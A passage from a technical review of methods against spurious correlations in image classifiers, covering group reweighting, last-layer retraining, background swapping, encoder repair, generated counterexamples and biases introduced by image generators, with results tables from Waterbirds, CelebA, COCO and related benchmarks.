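| Equal total weight per group | 88.0 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

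Most of the improvement comes from reweighting. Group DRO adds a further gain of only one and a half to two times its statistical uncertainty, so these two datasets are modest evidence that the more complicated method is better. The difference was much clearer on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, while reweighting reached 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

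### Why large networks also need regularisation

A weight of 21.4 has little effect on an image that the network already classifies correctly with confidence. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.999, the loss is 0.001 and the weighted loss is only 0.02. A large network can reach this confidence on every training image by memorising the rare ones. All the group losses are then close to zero, so little difference remains between standard training, reweighting and group DRO.

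Regularisation makes memorising harder. Sagawa and colleagues penalised large network weights, raising the penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Penalty | Training images (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | usual | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO | usual | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | strong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
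| Group DRO | strong | 97.5 | 84.6 |

Regularisation alone makes the problem worse. A network that can't memorise every image has to get some wrong, and under standard training those errors fall on the smallest groups because they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this, so the network has to learn a pattern that works for waterbirds on land as a group, which carries over to new images much better. On CelebA, group DRO with the usual regularisation penalty had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training, 41.1%. With a stronger penalty, it reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for standard training. Stopping training early worked about as well as the stronger penalty.

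Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and test images. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, which raises the loss more for small groups and so makes training focus on them more. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the correction was too large, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

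### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it may be unnecessary. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with a network trained in the standard way. The developer keeps the encoder fixed and replaces the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs for each label, so training it amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes at most.

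For Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR takes its balanced images from the validation set. It repeats the regression on ten random balanced selections and averages the results, with a penalty that favours giving most of the encoder's numbers zero weight. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO. Images that weren't used to train the encoder work better than reused training images, probably because the encoder has already memorised many of the training images.

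DFR can only work if the encoder has learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on different versions of Waterbirds and showing them birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, original test images (%) | Worst group, birds on grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each bird equally often on land and water | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
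| 100% on the matching background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without counterexamples recognised birds against a grey background almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. It had the information needed to classify the bird, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned most of the bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder picture below. When the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a logistic regression could recover it from the encoder even if the easy digit had always predicted the label in training. With photographs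 of cars and trucks, it recovered the harder picture with high accuracy only if the digit had predicted the wrong label for some of the training images, though one percent of the images was enough.

Some information does get lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers rather than only the last, and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

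An experiment on texture also shows the limits of retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures from which an image program had removed the original textures. This raised shape bias, the measure Geirhos and Michaelis used, from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### Guessing the counterexamples from a first model's mistakes

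If nobody has labelled the groups, a model that relies on the cue can help find the counterexamples, because it misclassifies many of them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, JTT, that trains a first model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images it misclassifies. JTT then trains a second model from the start, showing it the misclassified images many times per epoch and the others once.

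Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the training examples that a first model misclassified, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

The first model finds counterexamples only roughly. Its mistakes on Waterbirds included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of all its mistakes. From the rates that Liu and colleagues report, one can estimate that the roughly 257 misclassified images also included about 70 landbirds on water, a handful of landbirds on land, and over 130 waterbirds on water. More than half of the images that JTT emphasises therefore fit the usual pairing. The first model probably got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label.

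These apparent selection errors are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the selected images, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every selected image with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the balance of the groups, including the balance between labels, rather than by finding especially informative images.

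If the first model trains too briefly, it misclassifies nearly everything, and if it trains too long, it memorises the counterexamples and makes no mistakes. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) avoids this problem by looking for mistakes on images that the first model hasn't trained on. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training data until it has fitted it completely, then retrain only the last layer on the other 20%. Each of those images gets a weight proportional to

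β_y · exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label, β_y gives rarer labels more weight, and γ controls how much the mistakes count. At γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one with the same label and p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, that setting gave the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight each, close to an even split, without using any group labels. A further penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one, so that accuracy on the large groups doesn't fall too far.

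*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that builds the division between easy and hard images into the classifier. The method splits each label in two by whether a first model classified the images correctly, for example into easy and hard waterbirds. It then trains a separate output for each half, and can repeat the split. For a new image, the highest output gives both the label and a hint about whether the image is typical. The hard images included 82% of landbirds on water in Waterbirds and 73% of blond men in CelebA. Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy that matches or approaches that of the best existing methods. They choose the number of splits without group labels, by checking accuracy on the groups the method has found.

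Garg and colleagues also derive how many of the first model's mistakes should be counterexamples. If a share ρ of the images follow the usual pairing, and the model follows the cue except for a share ε of its answers, then the share of counterexamples among its mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives a share of 72%. The share falls to 32% if the model makes more mistakes for other reasons (ε = 0.10). In JTT's selection on Waterbirds, the actual share was about 46%.

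Wrong labels are a particularly damaging source of other mistakes. A model that relies on the background cannot distinguish a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" from a real counterexample. Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, spread evenly over the groups, and the first model used only the background. It would misclassify 228 of the 240 real counterexamples and 228 ordinary images with wrong labels. Half the images used most often to train the second model would therefore have wrong labels.

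Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose a way around this that doesn't depend on a model's mistakes. They build a reference set from validation images with correct labels and known groups, giving most weight to counterexamples. They then compare the encoder's outputs for the training images with its outputs for reference images of the same label. Training images that fit the reference set well get more weight, and those that don't, including many mislabelled ones, get less. According to Jo and colleagues, the method still works when the wrong labels are concentrated in the small groups, where an earlier label-correction method did much worse. However, the developer again needs some images with group labels.

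### Removing gender from the encoder's output

The methods so far change how much each image counts. Another approach is to try to remove the cue from the encoder's output so that later layers can't use it. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* applies this approach to models that recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, where the cue is the person's gender.

The paper first measures leakage, which is how much gender information a model's predictions contain. A small network, called the attacker, predicts the person's gender from the model's object scores without seeing the image. It is trained and tested on equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the ordinary COCO model, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time.

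Some leakage is unavoidable, because even the correct object labels predict gender in 67.7% of cases. A fair comparison also has to allow for the model's mistakes, since random errors hide some of the information in the labels. The researchers therefore added random errors to the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the model. If a stands for this level of accuracy, the amplification is

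Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_M is the attacker's success with the model's answers and λ_D its success with the altered labels. For the ordinary COCO model, Δ was 70.5 − 60.5, or about 10 percentage points, although nobody had trained the model to predict gender.

The researchers then removed images until every object appeared about equally often with women and men. This left little information about gender in the labels, but amplification didn't fall. The table shows the COCO results for this and the other remedies they tried. F1 combines the share of predicted objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the model finds.

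| Training | Leakage from the model (%) | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels (%) | Δ (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.5 | 60.5 | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| Objects balanced by gender | 63.2 | 52.9 | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.5 | 60.2 | 9.3 | 51.8 |
| People blacked out along their outlines | 65.7 | 59.8 | 6.0 | 48.7 |
| Adversarial removal | 64.9 | 60.4 | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial removal on balanced data | 54.9 | 52.4 | 2.5 | 39.0 |

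The likely reason is that researchers can balance a dataset only on features that have been labelled. In the paper's example, a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking pictures. A model can then use children as a cue for cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so balancing on those labels leaves many such correlations in place.

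Balancing reduced the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156, but the loss of data doesn't explain the result. A model trained on so little data might rely more on cues, but Δ was still 9.7 with a milder version of balancing, which allowed up to twice as many images of one gender for each object and kept about two thirds of the images and nearly all of the accuracy. Balancing did lower the total leakage from 70.5% to 63.2% by removing the part that came from the labels, but the part that the model added remained.

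Adversarial removal, which gave the best compromise, trains two networks against each other. One, the critic, tries to predict gender from the encoder's output h. The other, the object model, minimises

L = L_objects − λ · L_critic(h)

so it improves its own score both by recognising objects and by making the critic fail. The number λ sets how much the second goal counts. DANN, the method in the chest X-ray study, uses the same idea. On COCO, it cut Δ by a little over half while F1 fell by 1.2 points. On imSitu, it cut Δ from 20.5 to 6.6 points for a loss of 2.3. Blacking out people was less effective and cost more accuracy, since it also hides the things they are holding.

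After the removal, the attacker still predicted gender better than it should have, and a stronger attacker might recover more. The method also needs gender labels for the training images. Most importantly, leakage measures how much the model's answers reveal about gender, not how often they are wrong for women or for men, so a developer who wants equal error rates has to measure those separately.

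### Why one method gets different scores

Published results for the same method on the same dataset can differ by more than ten percentage points. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Two of its sources, Yadav and colleagues and Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, proposed other methods and listed group DRO for comparison.

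| Source | Standard training (%) | Group DRO (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1 | 78.6 | 9.5 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9 | 82.2 | 7.3 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8 | 91.6 | 20.8 |

An important difference is how the researchers chose the final model from candidates trained with different settings and numbers of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for that set. In their June 2026 comparison, Roder and Schweighofer picked by ordinary validation accuracy to avoid using information about the cue. Yadav and colleagues list group DRO as using group labels for both training and validation.

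Liu and colleagues changed only whether they tuned for worst-group or average accuracy, which avoids the other differences that confound comparisons between papers. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when they tuned it for the worst group and 62.5% when they tuned it for the average. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. The worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure, which also uses a biased first model, fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. Tuning for the average typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which a large network memorises the counterexamples.

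JTT doesn't need group labels for training, but to work well it needs some in the validation set, though not many. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, it still reached 86.9%, but with half that number it fell to 76.0%. Qiu and colleagues also tuned AFR on validation images with group labels. Without those labels, AFR reached 78.6% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, less than four points above standard training.

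Training details also affect results. Yadav and colleagues found that group DRO is very sensitive in its first epochs, when a few unusual images in a small group can dominate. Their own method weights groups equally for the first two epochs, and its worst-group accuracy fell by about 4.8 points without this step. Even standard training ranges from 63.7% to 74.9% in the table, so a method's gain over standard training in the same paper is more informative than its score alone.

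Many of the scores in such tables are also copied from earlier work. Park and colleagues took their scores for standard training and group DRO from an earlier benchmark study, and Garg and colleagues mark several of theirs as copied from previous papers. When five papers give the same figure for group DRO, they may all be reporting the result of a single experiment.

The relevant score depends on whether the developer has group labels. Anyone who can use group DRO has them for the training images and could set some of those images aside for validation, so the results above 90% are the better guide to its performance. A developer with no group labels should expect JTT to score closer to 62.5% than to 86.7%.

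DFR's results vary much less, probably because it has only one setting to tune and its small balanced set already contains the group information. It reached 92.9% in the original paper and 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a developer who has images with group labels should train on them instead of using them only to choose between models. On Waterbirds, JTT and DFR used group labels from the same validation set. JTT used them only for tuning, while DFR also used them to train the last layer and did six points better on the worst group.

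## Creating counterexamples when the training data has none

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier that uses only the background and one that uses only the bird can make the same predictions on every training image, so they have the same training loss. To keep training from favoring the easier feature, a person has to provide information, in some form, that the label refers to the bird.

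In their June 2026 comparison, Roder and Schweighofer trained each method twice, once on all of Waterbirds and once without the 240 counterexamples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on a test set that contains all four groups.

| Method | Trained with counterexamples (%) | Trained without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Standard training with heavy image distortion | 74.3 | 15.9 |
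| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Older method with exact outlines of every bird | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Without counterexamples, group DRO has only two groups to balance, one for each label, and a model can classify both correctly from the background alone. DFR has no images with which to retrain the last layer to rely on the bird rather than the background. The encoder probably still contains the information needed to identify the bird, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained without counterexamples could recognise birds on plain grey.

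Heavy distortion means blending pairs of images, pasting patches of one into another and shifting the colours. It varies the images a lot but doesn't separate the bird from its background, and Roder and Schweighofer suspect it made the network rely on the background even more. The two methods that still worked without counterexamples both use information about which pixels belong to the bird.

### Cutting out the object and swapping the background

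Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, makes counterexamples by putting each bird in front of other birds' backgrounds. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. **Mark the object.** One annotator went through 287 training images, each divided into a 16-by-16 grid, and marked every square that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours.
2. **Learn a mask.** A small network learns from these grids to estimate, for each square of any training image, how likely it is to contain part of the bird.
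3. **Separate bird and background.** A strict threshold selects the squares to cut out as the bird, so that little scenery comes along. A looser one selects the squares to delete from the background, so that no part of the bird stays behind.
4. **Fill the hole.** An image-filling network called AOT-GAN paints over the deleted squares to make a complete landscape.
5. **Recombine.** The program picks a bird, turns, resizes and shifts it a little, and pastes it onto a landscape. To choose the landscape, it picks one of the two labels at random and then takes a background from an image with that label.
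6. **Train.** The classifier gets standard training on the new images.

This works without background labels. When all the training images follow the usual pairing, picking a bird label at random and then a background from an image with that label gives every bird a water background half the time. Picking at random from all backgrounds instead gives every bird a land background about 77% of the time. This also breaks the link between bird and background, because the share is the same for waterbirds and landbirds. Worst-group accuracy with this simpler rule was 91.7%, almost as high as the 92.2% in the table.

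The outside knowledge comes from the annotator's marks. In the snowboarder study, COCO's outlines of people provided similar knowledge for training the Equalizer. The older method in the table needs an exact outline for every training image and also trains the classifier to be less confident about the label when the bird is missing.

Most parts of the procedure can be quite rough. Filling the hole with the background's average colour instead of using AOT-GAN lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Finer grids helped a little if there were enough marked images, but coarser grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 squares did much worse.

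But the masks have to cover the whole bird. Roder and Schweighofer simulated a generous annotator, who marks a square if even one pixel belongs to the bird, and a stingy one, who marks it only if the bird fills it. The generous marks lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, while the stingy ones lowered it sharply. Stingy marks leave the bird's edges out of the cut-out, and those edges probably stay in the background. A landscape that still contains a duck's feet and bill would still indicate the original bird's label.

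Waterbirds is a favourable test for this method, because its creators also made it by pasting birds onto landscapes. Roder and Schweighofer chose the settings for all the methods partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, using the version of Waterbirds with counterexamples. A developer with no counterexamples at all couldn't do that.

For their vehicle test, they used generated images instead of pasted ones, showing sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, such as a city or a highway. Each type of vehicle appeared in two settings in training and in the other two in testing. Accuracy on the worst group was 9.5% with standard training, 4.8% with group DRO and 87.2% with background swapping. Replacing the learned masks with exact outlines raised background swapping's accuracy by only about 3 points, to 90.1%.

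### Training an encoder to ignore the background

Developers have to repeat background swapping for each new classification task. In May 2026, Zaazou and Thomas proposed repairing the encoder once for a broad kind of object, such as birds or vehicles, so that developers can train several classifiers on it. The repaired encoder is meant to produce nearly the same list of numbers for an object regardless of its background.

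Their method, called BAP, builds on their finding that the encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 represent a scene roughly as a sum,

z ≈ v_object + v_background

where z is the encoder's output for the whole picture. In the first phase, they paste one cut-out object onto K random backgrounds, run the pictures through the original encoder and average the outputs. The average is approximately

v_object + (1/K) Σ v_background,k

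As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so contains no information about the label. They scale the result to length 1 and call it the object's anchor, a.

In the second phase, they paste the same object onto new random backgrounds and adjust the encoder f to minimise

1 − cos(f(x), a)

for each picture x. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when the encoder's output for the picture matches the anchor. Afterwards the encoder stays fixed, and a developer trains only a simple classifier on its output.

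On Waterbirds without counterexamples, this raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 91.8%. Zaazou and Thomas also trained a control on the same pasted pictures, using ordinary training with the correct labels instead of anchors. It reached 71.4%, so training on objects against random backgrounds accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement.

Two further experiments help explain why the method works. When the researchers built each anchor from one background instead of 16, worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 87.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from making many pictures of an object match one target. They then replaced the separate anchors, which preserve the differences between species, with two arbitrary targets, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but it fell to 11.7% on a task that required telling bramblings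 from bulbuls in natural photographs. This is partly by design, because both are landbirds and the encoder had learned to represent all landbirds identically.

The method also helped with natural photographs. On two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal, worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points. It rose by about 30 points in a test where all the training photographs of cars showed grass and all those of trucks showed water. The cut-out vehicles included no trucks, so the encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds for vehicles it hadn't seen during the repair.

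The method needs few cut-outs. With 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, worst-group accuracy stayed within 3 points of the result with about 5,000 birds. Masks that trimmed the bird's edges lowered worst-group accuracy only from 91.6% to 90.5%, while rectangular boxes, which include some of the original scenery, lowered it to 82.5%. Trimming may do less harm here than in background swapping because the new landscapes come from a separate collection and can't contain pieces of the training birds.

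The repair removes knowledge that other tasks may need. The original CLIP encoder recognised 93% of classrooms and 81% of oceans, but the version repaired for birds recognised 0% of classrooms and 1% of oceans. Training the whole encoder further on the biased data also undoes the repair, so developers have to keep its weights frozen.

### Women in kitchens and men on construction sites

Zaazou and Thomas also tested whether the repair prevents a classifier from inferring a person's gender from a stereotyped setting. They cut people out of COCO photographs, placed each one on plain grey, and used a larger CLIP model to label the cut-outs "man" or "woman". They dropped people whose labels had very low or nearly full confidence, then sampled evenly across the remaining confidence levels so that easy cases wouldn't dominate. This left 3,000 training images and 1,000 test images of each gender.

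For training, they pasted the women into kitchens and the men onto construction sites or excavations. This pattern held for 95% of the images in one version of the training set and all of them in the other. The test images showed women and men equally often in both settings, with backgrounds that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a simple classifier trained on each encoder's output. Unlike the others, the control also had ordinary training on people against random backgrounds.

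| Encoder | CLIP, 95% stereotyped (%) | CLIP, 100% stereotyped (%) | SigLIP 2, 95% stereotyped (%) | SigLIP 2, 100% stereotyped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 23.4 | 5.3 | 32.3 | 9.3 |
| Control: ordinary training on random backgrounds | 73.8 | 64.6 | 76.2 | 63.5 |
| Repaired with anchors | 75.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

With fully stereotyped training data, the classifier built on the unrepaired CLIP encoder had 49.6% accuracy on average and 5.3% for the worst group. A rule that labels everyone in a kitchen a woman and everyone on a construction site a man would score 50% on average and 0% for the worst group. The classifier therefore relied almost entirely on the setting, even though the person filled much of the picture.

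The 5.3% came from training a classifier on the stereotyped pictures. In its usual form, without that training, CLIP had a zero-shot accuracy of 48.3% on these pictures for the worst group. The repair also raised this zero-shot accuracy, but only to 57.1%.

Ordinary training on random backgrounds could also produce most of the rise from 5.3% to 74.7%, since the control reached 64.6%. The anchors added another 10 points. When 5% of the training images were counterexamples, the control did about as well as the anchors, and slightly better with SigLIP 2. The clearest advantage of the anchors is that accuracy hardly drops when the last counterexamples are removed.

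The gender labels record only how the larger CLIP model classified each person's appearance, so the final accuracy measures agreement with that model. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels or from people whose gender isn't clear from the picture. The grey backgrounds prevented the labelling model from relying on kitchens and construction sites. The cut-outs still include clothes, though, so a classifier could use an apron or a hard hat as a cue, and this repair wouldn't stop it.

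### Generating new backgrounds and new images

Image generators can create settings that don't appear in the training data. In July 2026, Yadav and colleagues used two pretrained models to find and outline the object in each training image, then had FLUX.1-Fill, an image generator, paint four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, they prompted it for an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. They then pasted the original bird back on top to undo any changes the generator had made to it, and discarded pictures in which the detector no longer found the bird.

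They then trained the encoder to give similar outputs for different versions of the same bird and different outputs for other pictures, and finished training with group DRO. The full method reached 92.5% on the worst group, compared with 89.6% for group DRO on the generated pictures without the matching step. As with the anchors, training the encoder to treat versions of an object alike helped more than adding the pictures alone.

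The Waterbirds training set still contained all of the real counterexamples, with group labels, so this result doesn't show that the method works without them. DFR scored 92.3% in the same table. A stronger test used MetaShift, a collection of photographs of cats and dogs. In the training images, cats appeared only with sofas or beds and dogs only with benches or bicycles, while the test images showed both animals on or near shelves. Standard training reached 61.3%, group DRO 67.1% and the new method 81.7%. Here too, a person supplied the knowledge, this time by asking the generator in writing for indoor scenes around dogs and outdoor scenes around cats.

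Adding images from a generator that gets no such guidance can lower worst-group accuracy. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for "a photo of" each kind of bird and used the pictures to double the size of the training set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5%, probably because the generator usually draws waterbirds on water.

Their own method tries to generate the rare combinations without anyone naming the cue. It uses CLIP's encoder to group the images of each label by similarity, then teaches Stable Diffusion a new word for each group. Stable Diffusion then generates more images for the small groups. They estimate that this raised the share of training images showing waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. Worst-group accuracy rose to 77.5%, and retraining the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images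 raised it to 89.5%.

The amount of generated data also mattered. With a quarter as many generated pictures, and before the last layer was retrained, worst-group accuracy was 65.9%, lower than with no generated pictures.

On Waterbirds, this method multiplies counterexamples that already exist. One of the small groups behind the improvement contained 25 photographs of waterbirds on land, and without such photographs the generator would have had nothing to copy. But the method also raised accuracy on MetaShift from 64.2% to 79.1%, even though no training image showed a dog on a sofa. Perhaps balancing the two settings in which each animal appeared weakened the link between animal and setting.

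### Biases that generators and editors bring in

Image generators learn from collections that contain their own spurious correlations. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that the usual ways of steering a generator reproduce the correlations in its training data. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested several generators with gender-neutral prompts for pictures of people in 12 occupations. Most of the athletes, chief executives and software developers were men, most of the nurses, hairdressers and librarians were women, and light skin dominated in most occupations. Using such pictures to fill gaps in a training set could strengthen the correlation a developer wanted to remove.

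Starting from a real photograph doesn't fully solve this. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three image-editing models 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They applied 20 instructions to each portrait, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None asked to change the person's race, gender or skin tone.

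Two vision-language models compared the 5,040 edited pictures with the originals. The models classified the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The rate of lightening was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of the pictures of white people.

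Human raters saw a smaller effect than the models did when they scored 500 of the edited pictures on a five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone. The raters averaged between 3.18 and 3.22 for the three editors, while the models averaged between 3.46 and 3.64 for the same pictures. The raters also found differences between racial groups, so the unequal treatment looks real. But the 62% to 71% may overstate how often a person would notice lighter skin.

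According to *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), most editors made the requested changes about equally well across genders and skin tones, but they made more unrequested changes to pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men. Pasting the original person back over the edited picture, as Yadav and colleagues did with birds, would avoid this problem when only the background needs to change.

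Medical images make it harder to decide what should stay the same. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three ways to decide what else should change when a developer edits one trait of a patient. The first keeps all other traits fixed. The second also changes whatever is statistically linked to the edited trait. The third uses a diagram of causes and effects, and changes only those other traits that the edited one influences.

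Suppose a disease is more common among the women in a hospital's data only because of how the hospital selected patients, and a developer wants to generate X-rays of men with the disease. If the program follows statistical links, adding the disease to a man's X-ray also makes the patient more likely to look female, which reproduces the correlation. Using a causal diagram with no arrow from disease to sex prevents this. Keeping every other trait fixed would also work here, but it can give wrong results when one trait affects another, as age affects many diseases.

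Ibrahim and colleagues report that adding pictures made with the causal approach to a training set can bring tangible benefits. But a person has to draw the causal diagram, because a correlation alone doesn't show which trait influences which.

### Using a pretrained model without further training

A developer can also avoid the biased training data by using zero-shot classification. Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a collection of generated pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings.

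Spawrious has two kinds of task. In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own usual background in training, but a tenth of the images show a background that all four breeds share. In the many-to-many tasks, each breed appears equally often on two backgrounds, and the test swaps the backgrounds between pairs of breeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CLIP and Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, were not trained on these tasks.

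| Test | Standard training (%) | Background swapping (%) | CLIP (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, trained with counterexamples | 74.9 | 93.0 | 31.5 | 70.6 |
| Waterbirds, trained without counterexamples | 33.4 | 92.2 | 31.5 | 70.6 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 88.9 | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 81.4 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
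| Dogs, many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 85.7 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 81.8 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 73.8 |

On Waterbirds, CLIP did far worse than standard training on data with counterexamples and about as badly as standard training on data without them. On the dog images, it beat standard training in five of the six tasks and beat background swapping in three.

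Roder and Schweighofer give two reasons for the difference. Dogs are very common in the large collection of pictures these models learned from, and breeds there are not strongly linked to particular backgrounds. People photograph corgis on beaches and in snow, so the collection already contains the counterexamples that the small training set lacks. Waterbirds, by contrast, are usually near water in any collection of photographs.

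The names of the labels probably matter too. "Corgi" is a common word that refers only to the animal, while "waterbird" and "landbird" are rarer words that also name the background. A lake may therefore match the text "waterbird" whatever bird is in front of it. The wording around the label also affects the score. Roder and Schweighofer gave CLIP only the class names, while Zaazou and Thomas averaged 40 different sentences for each label and got 51.3% on Waterbirds with a smaller CLIP model. The two tests differ in more than wording, but a single zero-shot score is clearly weak evidence of how CLIP performs in general.

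Qwen3-VL did much better on Waterbirds, partly because its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance dropped significantly without that instruction, though they don't say by how much. The instruction provides the same kind of knowledge as the annotator's marks and takes seconds to write. But the model follows it only partly, since background swapping still did more than 20 points better on the worst group.

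Before relying on a pretrained model, a developer therefore needs at least a small test set with counterexamples. The model's success on dogs wouldn't have revealed its failure on waterbirds.

### Cues that nobody can cut out

Background swapping and the anchor method both work only when a mask can separate the cue from the object. Zaazou and Thomas say that their method wouldn't work for hair colour and gender in CelebA. The signs of gender are in the face and often in the hairstyle, so a cutout of the hair would still contain some of them, and replacing the background would remove none of them.

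Image editors could create counterexamples by changing a person's gender while keeping the hair colour, but they often can't separate the two. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes fast editing methods that sometimes change hair colour and gender together because the two are correlated. If a developer tries to create a picture of a blond man and gets a blond woman, the new picture adds to the imbalance in the training data.

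Luo and colleagues generated whole new faces instead of moving pieces of old ones, and reached 85.7% on the worst group in CelebA, compared with 44.6% for standard training. But their generator could learn from the 1,387 real blond men in the training set. Their method worked much less well on photographs of skin lesions, where the cues include hairs and gel bubbles. Its AUC there was 57.8%, the best of the four methods they compared but only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

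Chest X-rays pose the same difficulty when the cue is a patient's age or race. If such a dataset has no counterexamples, collecting even a few real ones may be more useful than trying to generate them, because DFR and the other reweighting methods could then use those examples.

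## Checking that a fix worked and what it cost

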